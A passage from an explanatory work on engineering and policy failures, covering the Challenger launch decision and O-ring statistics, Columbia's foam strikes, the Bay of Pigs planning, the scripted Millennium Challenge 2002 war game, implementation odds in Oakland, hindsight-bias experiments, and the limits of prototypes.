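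Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, appealed to the original requirement instead. He understood that the booster was supposed to be qualified only from 40 to 90°F. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the joints froze.

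George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then met privately, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this, because most earlier flights had come back with undamaged field joints and none had failed.

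The officials with final authority over the launch did not hear about the dispute. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

### Why the temperature effect was hard to see

That night, the managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. In the field joints, there had been seven such flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four were cold and three were warm, so temperature does not seem to matter. But the picture changes if the undamaged flights are counted as well (leaving out one whose boosters sank):

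| Joint temperature | Damaged field joint | No damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of these 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

$$\frac{7}{23}\times\frac{6}{22}\times\frac{5}{21}\times\frac{4}{20}\approx0.004,$$

or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from looking at the results. The stronger leak checks are another possible explanation, since all four cold flights came after NASA had introduced them for field joints. Among only the 15 flights after that change, six had damage, and the chance of the same pattern is still just 1 in 91.

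Which joints are counted matters more. With nozzle damage included, ten of the 19 warm flights had some damage, and the chance of the pattern arising by luck rises to about 1 in 9. An engineer who combined the two kinds of joint could therefore have missed the pattern even with every flight on the chart.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same 23 flights to estimate the danger at Challenger's joint temperature of 31°F. They fitted a curve for the chance $p$ that any one of the six field-joint O-rings nearest the gas would suffer damage at temperature $t$:

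$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5.085-0.1156t)}}.$$

"Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" estimates the chance of damage to an O-ring as 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. Damage did not usually lead to a leak, so the paper also estimates how often it would progress to complete failure of a joint. It puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

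These numbers are very uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the data are compatible with anything from about one damaged ring to all six. The statisticians also knew from the accident which joint to study. But deciding to wait for warmer weather did not require a precise estimate. A rough chart of all the flights would have supported Boisjoly, who told NASA that night that he could not quantify his concern. NASA had little interest in such analysis. Its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything".

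The record of safe flights was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If each flight has a chance $q$ of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights is $(1-q)^{24}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is about 12%. Only seven flights had damaged field joints, and the chance of seven safe returns is still 5% when the risk per flight is about 35%.

### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during the launch and damaged the front edge of the left wing, which let hot gas into the wing on re-entry.

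The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had accepted foam strikes in much the same way as O-ring erosion. The original design did not allow for debris from the tank, but foam may have come off on every flight. On about 10% of the flights with usable images, it came from the bipod ramp, near the struts that attached the shuttle to the tank. The strikes damaged heat-resistant tiles, which technicians already expected to replace between flights, so engineers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem. They classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced this term after Challenger to direct attention to unfamiliar problems, so familiar ones received less attention.

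In October 2002, a large piece of bipod foam hit one of the boosters. Managers had recorded earlier losses of this kind as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a lower status and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. NASA had never tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing. Its experience was mostly of damage to tiles, which could not show whether the wing edge would survive a strike.

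The Board also states that NASA lowered the O-ring joint's criticality rating before Challenger, but the documents that the Rogers Commission quotes show that NASA raised it, from 1R to the more serious 1. Managers kept relying on the backup ring despite the stricter rating.

### Did people follow the rules or break them?

In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that the decisions made sense to the people who made them. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and a flight without damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest correction had worked. NASA did stop flying for problems it considered clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Managers and engineers believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the procedures. Senior officials did not intervene because they depended on the project's own engineers for information, a condition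 Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

The Rogers Commission placed more blame on managers. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The House Committee on Science and Technology emphasised pressure from NASA's attempt to reach 24 flights a year. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Board replied that NASA's managers, unlike a person playing Russian roulette, did not believe death might be imminent, and that the comparison works only in hindsight.

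Vaughan's account explains the years of acceptance better than recklessness among managers does. In August 1985, Thiokol told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying, and Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. But "following the rules" does not fit everything in the record. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme office in Houston, but it did not report this one. Several engineers had also objected in writing. Boisjoly warned of "loss of human life" in July 1985, and in October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with "HELP!"

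The Columbia accident gives some support to Vaughan's theory. After Challenger, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible and others retired early, yet different people accepted foam strikes 17 years later. But Vaughan worked on the Columbia Board's staff, and the Board used her Challenger research to compare the two accidents, so its findings are not an independent test of her theory. The Board also held that individuals remain responsible for their actions, even when the organisation makes a bad decision easy.

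### When a harmless anomaly is a reason to continue

Engineers cannot stop for every surprise. They learn how much margin a design has partly by finding unexpected wear, explaining it and showing that it is tolerable. The shuttle would hardly have flown if NASA had grounded it for every anomaly. Choosing warning thresholds is more useful than reacting to everything, and *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* offers a framework for doing so.

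Accepting an anomaly is easier to defend if engineers can explain its cause well enough to predict when it will get worse. The Columbia Board concluded that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never why. Thiokol did have a partial explanation, the holes in the putty, and used it to calculate the maximum erosion of 90 thousandths of an inch. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Commission, thought the calculation for the field joint should also have become suspect when flight 51-B exceeded that maximum. Marshall kept the calculation, arguing that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.

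A limit set in advance also helps, provided that reviewers cannot raise it because a flight returned safely. If NASA had agreed in 1984 to stop flying whenever erosion exceeded 90 thousandths of an inch anywhere, it would have grounded the shuttle in the summer of 1985. But erosion on flights 51-C and 61-C stayed well within that limit, so NASA would have needed a separate temperature limit to stop Challenger from launching in the cold.

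Reviewers from outside the project are less likely to take its past decisions as their starting point, but they need the power to enforce their recommendations. In 1980 a committee that NASA had appointed to examine the whole shuttle asked for full-scale firings with propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, and for a pressure test with one O-ring removed. NASA replied that tests already completed or under way were enough. Its own safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were supposed to check. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. But according to Vaughan, the agency left each centre's safety staff reporting to that centre's director, and they still did when foam hit Columbia.

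## Military and policy plans that fail when people react

People may change what they do when they learn of a plan, whereas rubber stiffens in the cold whether or not engineers have planned for it. Military campaigns and government programmes depend on many separate organisations, each with its own aims, and in war an opponent also wants the plan to fail.

An opponent makes a rare weakness much more dangerous. If a base has ten gates and one is unlocked, a stranger who tries one gate at random has a one in ten chance of getting in, but an intruder who tries them all will always get in. Walkers on the Millennium Bridge also reacted to the bridge, but in much the same way each time, so Arup could measure the effect and install dampers. An opponent, by contrast, can see that a weakness has been corrected and look for another.

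### What the Joint Chiefs reviewed

In 1960 the CIA began preparing Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. John F. Kennedy inherited the plan when he became president in January 1961 and asked for a reassessment. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent their evaluation to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The exiles then intended to land by sea and air near Trinidad, a town on the south coast, and hold a beachhead long enough to form a provisional government and set off uprisings. If they lost the beachhead, they would join guerrillas in the mountains.

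The Chiefs' staff examined the landing closely. They described the size of each beach and the parachutists' drop zone, and estimated that the Cuban Army could not attack in strength until two days after the landing and would probably need two more to prepare a coordinated attack. They also found serious faults. The rifle companies had never practised an amphibious landing, only 18 of the 826 ground troops had logistic duties, and the shipping left no margin for error. Supplies would last if nobody opposed the landing, but would run out against "moderate, determined resistance".

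The staff were much vaguer about how Cubans would respond. The plan included weapons for 1,500 local volunteers, and the staff wrote that this support "will undoubtedly develop but the numbers cannot be estimated". They listed the degree of popular support and the Cuban Army's ability to counterattack as unknown. Yet they concluded that without an uprising or substantial reinforcements, the army could eventually destroy the beachhead.

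The reviewers had found the condition the plan depended on, and they asked for "continuous evaluation" of it until somebody decided whether to go ahead. The CIA's inspector general later concluded that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers, according to the National Security Archive (2026). The office of Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, disputed the inspector general's conclusions.

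### What "a fair chance" meant

The Chiefs' evaluation concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, traces how differently people understood the phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, said he had meant it as a warning, like a grade of C. McNamara recalled reading it that way too. But David Shoup, head of the Marine Corps, said the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

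About fifteen years later, Gray told a historian that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what "a fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice Gray's figure. Gray wrote no number in 1961, so his figure depends on memory. He may have remembered the Chiefs as more doubtful than they were, since he knew by then that the invasion had failed.

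Even with a numerical estimate, Kennedy would still have had to decide whether to invade. Friedman also describes how Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30 or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that the discussion left him more confused rather than more certain. But he at least knew that his advisers disagreed, whereas Kennedy apparently didn't know that his did.

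### A different plan by April

On 11 March, Kennedy refused to approve the Trinidad plan because it involved the United States too openly. Four days later, the CIA proposed landing about 100 miles to the west, at the Bay of Pigs. An airstrip there could take bombers, so the exiles' air support would seem to come from inside Cuba. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes the changes that followed:

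| | Plan the Chiefs reviewed in February | Invasion in April |
|---|---|---|
| Landing site | Near the town of Trinidad | Thinly populated swamp |
| If the beachhead fell | Join guerrillas in the mountains | Withdraw the whole force |
| Air strikes on Cuban airfields | The day before the landing and the day itself | Two days before; Kennedy called off the dawn strikes on the day |

In a brief second review, the Chiefs called the new site "feasible", though less promising than Trinidad. They warned that few Cubans might be able to reach the invaders there, which made an uprising less likely. Kennedy later appointed a group under General Maxwell Taylor to investigate the failure. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of one of the group's sessions records someone asking where the Chiefs' evaluation of the new plan mentioned air strikes. The reply was that it didn't, because at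 that stage there was "no plan—only concepts".

According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of his interview, McNamara told Taylor's group that the chances of success had kept changing. A larger force had raised them, while the new site and weaker air support had lowered them. Officials also kept some beliefs from the old plan after it changed. Bissell told Kennedy on 29 March that the exiles would have to withdraw if the landing failed. Yet the group found that the belief that the exiles could become guerrillas had "greatly influenced" the president and his senior officials when they approved the invasion.

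The decision about the air strikes shows how each agency pursued its own aims. Exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields on 15 April but destroyed only part of the air force. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, worried about a debate on Cuba at the United Nations, and on his advice Kennedy called off the strikes planned for dawn on 17 April. Two CIA officials protested but declined Rusk's offer to let them speak to Kennedy. Taylor's group, the Cuba Study Group (1961), found that nobody below the president could coordinate the agencies. Senior officials had given direction at improvised meetings, with no written plans to consider and no arrangement for recording their decisions.

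On the morning of the landing, Cuban aircraft sank two freighters, one carrying a ten-day reserve of ammunition. The other ships fled, and one got 218 miles south of Cuba before the US Navy stopped it. The exiles ran short of ammunition and surrendered on 19 April. Cuban T-33 jet trainers were especially effective against the exiles' bombers. The Chiefs had warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba had jets, but their February list of Cuban aircraft contained no T-33s.

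Colonel Jack Hawkins, who ran the military side of the operation, concluded that cancelling the strikes had "doomed" it. The loss of the ships supports his view, at least as an explanation of how quickly the exiles lost. But by the Chiefs' reasoning, a well-supplied brigade would eventually have lost too, unless Cubans rose up or reinforcements arrived. The Cuban government also had time to prepare. Four months earlier, its agents had reported on the training base in Guatemala, where they estimated there were 48 bombers.

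### A war game with an opponent

Military planners can test a plan by having someone play the enemy and try to defeat it. US Joint Forces Command did this in July and August 2002 in an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost $250 million according to the National Security Archive (2024). More than 13,500 service members took part, some in real manoeuvres and others in computer simulations. The command used the exercise, which was set in 2007, to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and coordination would let American forces ("Blue") win quickly.

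Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, "Red". In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he explains why he attacked first. Blue had moved large forces into the Gulf, ignored his offers to talk, and sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, so he knew roughly when to expect an attack. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. He then struck Blue's fleet with missiles, aircraft and ships at once. The fleet had 16 ships, according to OODA Loop, which draws on the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*.

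A retired naval officer who assessed the damage judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

Two days later, the controllers began giving orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. They had Red switch on air defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that did not clear a path for Blue's aircraft, the controllers would turn the defences off. Under the night rules of 29 July, only Blue could start a fight on land. The exercise director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. In August, when Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four islands, the controllers had Red's forces on two of them surrender. Blue could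 not find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that the controllers had "scripted" a Blue victory and that the exercise could count only as training. The controllers had practical reasons for at least some of their decisions. They had too few staff to run full operations around the clock, and real troops were waiting to carry out manoeuvres on fixed dates. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended restoring Blue's destroyed forces on the grounds that they would otherwise have sat idle for the remaining 13 days.

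Joint Forces Command called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The military communications association AFCEA reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts. But according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review limits on Red's freedom that ensured a Blue win.

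### How the exercise lost its value as a test

Pace's argument justifies restoring the ships but not scripting the battles that followed. Controllers could have recorded the first result, restored the fleet and let Van Riper try to sink it again. Blue would have had its 13 days of practice, and the command would have learned whether the first attack had succeeded by luck.

Suppose a sound concept wins 80% of freely played games and an unsound one wins 30%. Somebody who thinks the concept has a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 73% after a win, since

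$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73.$$

If the controllers guarantee the win, both percentages become 100 and the estimate stays at 50%. The game may still be good training, but winning it is not evidence that the concept works.

The simulation had faults that favored each side, so the opening attack does not prove that Red would have sunk a real fleet. One type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the naval officer removed all hits by those aircraft-launched missiles, his count fell by only one ship. Van Riper complained that Blue fired anti-missile weapons that would not exist in such numbers by 2007. He also acknowledged that he could not observe some of the technical and procedural changes that the exercise was supposed to assess.

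Red's communications are better evidence of what an opponent who is free to choose its own moves can reveal. The controllers' intelligence staff assumed that once Blue had bombed Red's network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. But Van Riper had planned for this and used couriers for sensitive messages and flashing lights from control towers to launch aircraft. The controllers accepted these methods only after detailed briefings, although information about them was already in Blue's database.

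### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A government programme can fail even when nobody opposes it. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal attempt to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million, mostly for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. It expected this to create about 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minority groups. Three years later, it had spent only about $3 million and created very few jobs.

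Most of those involved supported the programme, but they had other priorities and disagreed about details. For example, the agency and the airline that would use the hangar argued over its rising cost and the airline's plan for hiring local people. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If the agreements are independent and each has probability $p$, the chance of getting all 70 is $p^{70}$, which is about 49% when $p$ is 99% and about 3% when $p$ is 95%.

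The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). The paradox is that governments do carry out many programmes, although the calculation makes this seem almost impossible. Bowen pointed out that an official who fails to get an agreement can try again. If each attempt has the same chance and officials make up to $r$ attempts, the chance of getting all 70 becomes

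$$\left(1-(1-p)^r\right)^{70}.$$

| Chance at each attempt | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 6% | 57% |

Officials can also bargain over several issues at once. If they combine the 70 agreements into ten packages, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. People may also join a programme because others have already committed to it. If the first ten agreements each have a 95% chance, and reaching them raises the chance of each of the other 60 to 99.5%, the overall chance is about 44%.

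Bowen's reply shows that the pessimistic result comes largely from assuming a single attempt at each of 70 independent decisions. But the repeated attempts in the table are also independent, which is optimistic because somebody who refused for a good reason will probably refuse again. If a second attempt succeeds only half the time, the chance of getting each agreement rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of getting all 70 is 17%, rather than the 84% that independent attempts would give.

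Repeated attempts take time, too. Even at three weeks per agreement, 70 agreements reached one after another take about four years. People also often want something in return for their consent, so officials may get all 70 agreements but for a different programme from the one reviewers approved.

### What a staff can check

A military or government staff can judge logistics, timing and consistency well because it can compare one part of a plan with another. The Chiefs' staff saw that 18 people were too few to supply a brigade under fire. Comparing two sets of orders might also have prevented a mistake on the last morning at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy had authorised Navy jets to protect the exiles' bombers for one hour, but the orders to the two forces gave times in different time zones, so the bombers went in before the jets and met Cuban fighters alone.

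The staff had nothing similar with which to check whether Cubans would rise up. A premortem, which seems to have reduced errors among army cadets, might have made somebody mention the danger, but the Chiefs had already written it down. They could still have shown how much the plan depended on it. Suppose the invasion had a 60% chance of success with an uprising and 5% without one. If the chance of an uprising near Trinidad was 45%, the overall chance was

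$$0.45\times60\%+0.55\times5\%\approx30\%,$$

which happens to match Gray's three in ten. If moving to a remote swamp cut the chance of an uprising to 10%, the overall chance fell to about 10%, even if every estimate of ships, ammunition and timing stayed the same.

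## Judging afterwards whether a failure was foreseeable

Hindsight bias may have affected David Gray's memory of the odds at the Bay of Pigs. It can also affect anyone who judges, after a failure, whether the reviewers should have foreseen it.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in a 1975 article, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli university students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage and estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of these outcomes had occurred. The outcome was different for each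 group, so three of the four sentences were false.

English-speaking students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across four events, students rated an outcome as more likely when they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

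The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won. An investigator reading a project's old memos after an accident may well overrate some of them in the same way.

Learning how an event ended can justify revising an estimate of how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students, who had also read an outcome, to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told it. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

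Later studies have usually found a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

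Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. In one failure, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 across all their comparisons combined. The report of the other failure has a similar title and describes its result in nearly the same words, so it may use the same data. So although hindsight bias is common, an inquiry cannot assume that it has distorted every judgement, or know by how much.

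### A drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision much like a design reviewer's. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to half an hour of evidence about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year.

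The instructions used a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Somebody is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its cost $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < P\times L.$$

With these figures, the city should hire an operator if the chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10% a year.

A third of the students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter. The judge told the jurors to estimate the chance of a flood from the information available when the city made its decision. About half of the jurors also heard a warning about hindsight.

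| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| Jurors, after the flood, with a warning | 25 | 14 (56%) |

Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable for a choice that 76% of the committee had made. With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

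Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the committee may have been the biased group, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. The evidence the students heard gives little support to this explanation, because the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the bridge.

The warning had almost no effect in the Duluth experiment. The judge reminded the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a benefit of even 20 points, but Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. Conklin, however, calls his own results "highly promising" in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022). JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on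 Hindsight* recommends his approach of instructing jurors before they hear the case, but the Duluth judge had also given part of the warning at the start.

Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may have to write down how else events could have turned out if their hindsight bias is to be reduced. Earlier experiments that reduced the bias had required people to state reasons why the outcome could have been different, whereas the jurors in this study only had to think about them.

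The jurors were students who did not deliberate, and a trial, unlike a committee meeting, may lead people to look for somebody to blame. Other experiments make these details a less likely explanation for the result. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, who judged harm more probable and the person responsible more negligent after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found the bias in professional judges too, although earlier evidence about judges had been inconsistent.

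### What "foreseeable" can mean

An inquiry that calls a failure foreseeable may be making any of three claims:

- **Somebody could have thought of it.** Anyone reading the binary search code could have asked how large the sum of two positions might get.
- **Somebody did think of it, and the people in charge did not act.** Roger Boisjoly warned of "loss of human life" six months before the Challenger accident.
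- **A reasonable review with limited time would have ranked it high enough to act on.** Reviewers of the Therac-25 had good reason to put the missing interlocks near the top of their list.

Somebody could have thought of nearly any failure beforehand, so it is hardly a criticism to say so. The swaying of the Millennium Bridge was foreseeable in this sense, because an article on a similar footbridge was already in print. Shebl's two hospital teams each listed possible failures, and most of these appeared on only one list. If a failure on only one list had occurred, an inquiry could have said truthfully that staff had foreseen it, although seven colleagues with the same instructions had not.

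An ignored warning is stronger evidence that a failure was foreseeable, but warnings can be wrong. If the NIST researchers are correct about corner winds, the engineer who raised the alarm at Citicorp was mistaken.

Whether the reviewers deserve criticism depends mainly on whether reasonable reviewers would have acted, which is also the hardest question to settle. An inquiry has to estimate how large the risk looked at the time and what else needed the reviewers' attention. Courts and regulators face the same difficulty when they decide after an accident whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

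### Did anyone see a clear path to the accident?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker warns that inquiries reconstruct a clear path to the accident that none of the participants saw. David Woods and colleagues, quoted in a commentary printed with Fischhoff's article, argue that reviewers who know the outcome overlook the uncertainties and competing demands people faced. Fischhoff compares reviewing events this way to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

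The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the same point about the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls being influenced by her book, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals that had been "buried in noise" before the attack.

Critics reply that this argument can excuse real neglect, because a manager who ignored a clear warning can say that it looked like noise. A dated document at least shows what somebody knew before the accident. For example, a Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS in 2012 contradicted an assumption in the company's safety case, so Boeing had reason to report it to the FAA even if no aircraft had ever crashed.

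Staff at Knight Capital did not generally read messages like the 97 e-mails about Power Peg, which now look like obvious warnings. Criticising Knight for not turning the e-mails into alerts is more reasonable than blaming each person who left one unopened.

The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can also be genuine evidence about the earlier risk and the quality of the decision, and that courts have been inconsistent about when to consider it. Suppose the Duluth committee thought the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 4% or 14%. Its best estimate would be 9%, too low to justify an operator. After a flood in the first winter, the chance that 14% was the right figure rises to

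$$\frac{0.5\times0.14}{0.5\times0.14+0.5\times0.04}\approx78\%,$$

and the best estimate becomes about 12%. The city should now hire an operator, even though it was reasonable not to hire one before.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from *outcome bias*, the assumption that people who cause accidents must have been careless. Because of outcome bias, a juror could correctly estimate the earlier risk at 12% and still wrongly call the city negligent.

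### Records, blind reviewers and false alarms

Reviewers can write down their predictions before anyone carries out the plan, because memories of predictions are unreliable. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

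A record written in advance may not stop people from feeling afterwards that they knew the outcome all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research, recording their plans before seeing the results, but this had almost no relation to how expected the results later seemed to them (a correlation of −0.01). The scientists reported their own impressions and chose whether to preregister, so the study does not show that records are useless. An inquiry can still check what a reviewer wrote in advance, whatever the reviewer now remembers. The record is most useful if it includes the concerns the reviewers set aside, their reasons for doing so, and a rough probability for each concern.

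An inquiry could also give the original documents to new reviewers who don't know what happened. The Duluth committee was, in effect, a group of such reviewers. If only 24% of people judging the same evidence in advance would have hired the operator, the city was not unusually careless to go without one. An inquiry would need a fairly large group, because if 24% of just 25 reviewers favored hiring, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

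An inquiry could have new reviewers judge the plan without telling them the outcome, but nobody seems to have tested this on engineering reviews. In law, the nearest equivalent is a split trial, in which jurors would decide whether the defendant had been negligent before learning the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski say this may be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but jurors can guess that something went wrong because there is a trial. Engineers would also recognise a famous accident, so it would help to choose a little-known project and mix its documents with those of similar projects that succeeded. The inquiry could then see how often the new reviewers object to sound plans.

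Those objections matter because a rule strict enough to catch one failure will usually stop some sound projects too. Suppose managers receive 200 equally serious warnings, four of which will lead to a failure if ignored. Investigating a warning costs $1 million and always prevents the failure if there is one. In Hand's formula, $P$ is 2% and $B$ is $1 million, so investigating all 200 is worthwhile if each failure would cost more than $50 million. If each would cost $500 million, the managers were wrong to ignore the warnings, although 98% were false alarms. If each would cost $10 million, ignoring them was reasonable, even though an inquiry will later find a warning that predicted the failure exactly. To tell which case it is dealing with, the inquiry also has to look for the 196 warnings that were false alarms.

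## What prototypes, simulation and staged rollout add

Managers who receive 200 warnings, only four of which will come true, can sometimes find the four by building a prototype, simulating the design on a computer, or releasing the product to a few users first. Because they observe how something behaves instead of judging a description of it, they may also discover a fault that nobody had thought of.

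### Prototypes

A prototype can reveal a physical effect that nobody included in the calculations. In the tank example, a prototype without the float switch would overflow the first time anybody filled it, because the sensor is slow. It took a pressure test to show that the shuttle booster's field joint opened under load.

A prototype can miss a failure because it usually differs from the product. A careful engineer would fill the prototype tank with water, so that a spill wouldn't burn anyone. But water doesn't leave the sticky deposit that jams the float, so the test could run for months without the failure appearing.

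A prototype's size can also make its results misleading. A one-tenth scale model of a bridge, built from the same material, has a thousandth of the bridge's weight, but each part has a hundredth of the cross-section. The model's own weight therefore causes only a tenth of the stress that the real bridge's weight will cause. Engineers can correct for this by loading the model with extra weight, but only because they know about the effect. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the small robot cars that researchers use to test driving software. The cars' real sensors and motors do not by themselves establish that a full-size car would behave the same way.

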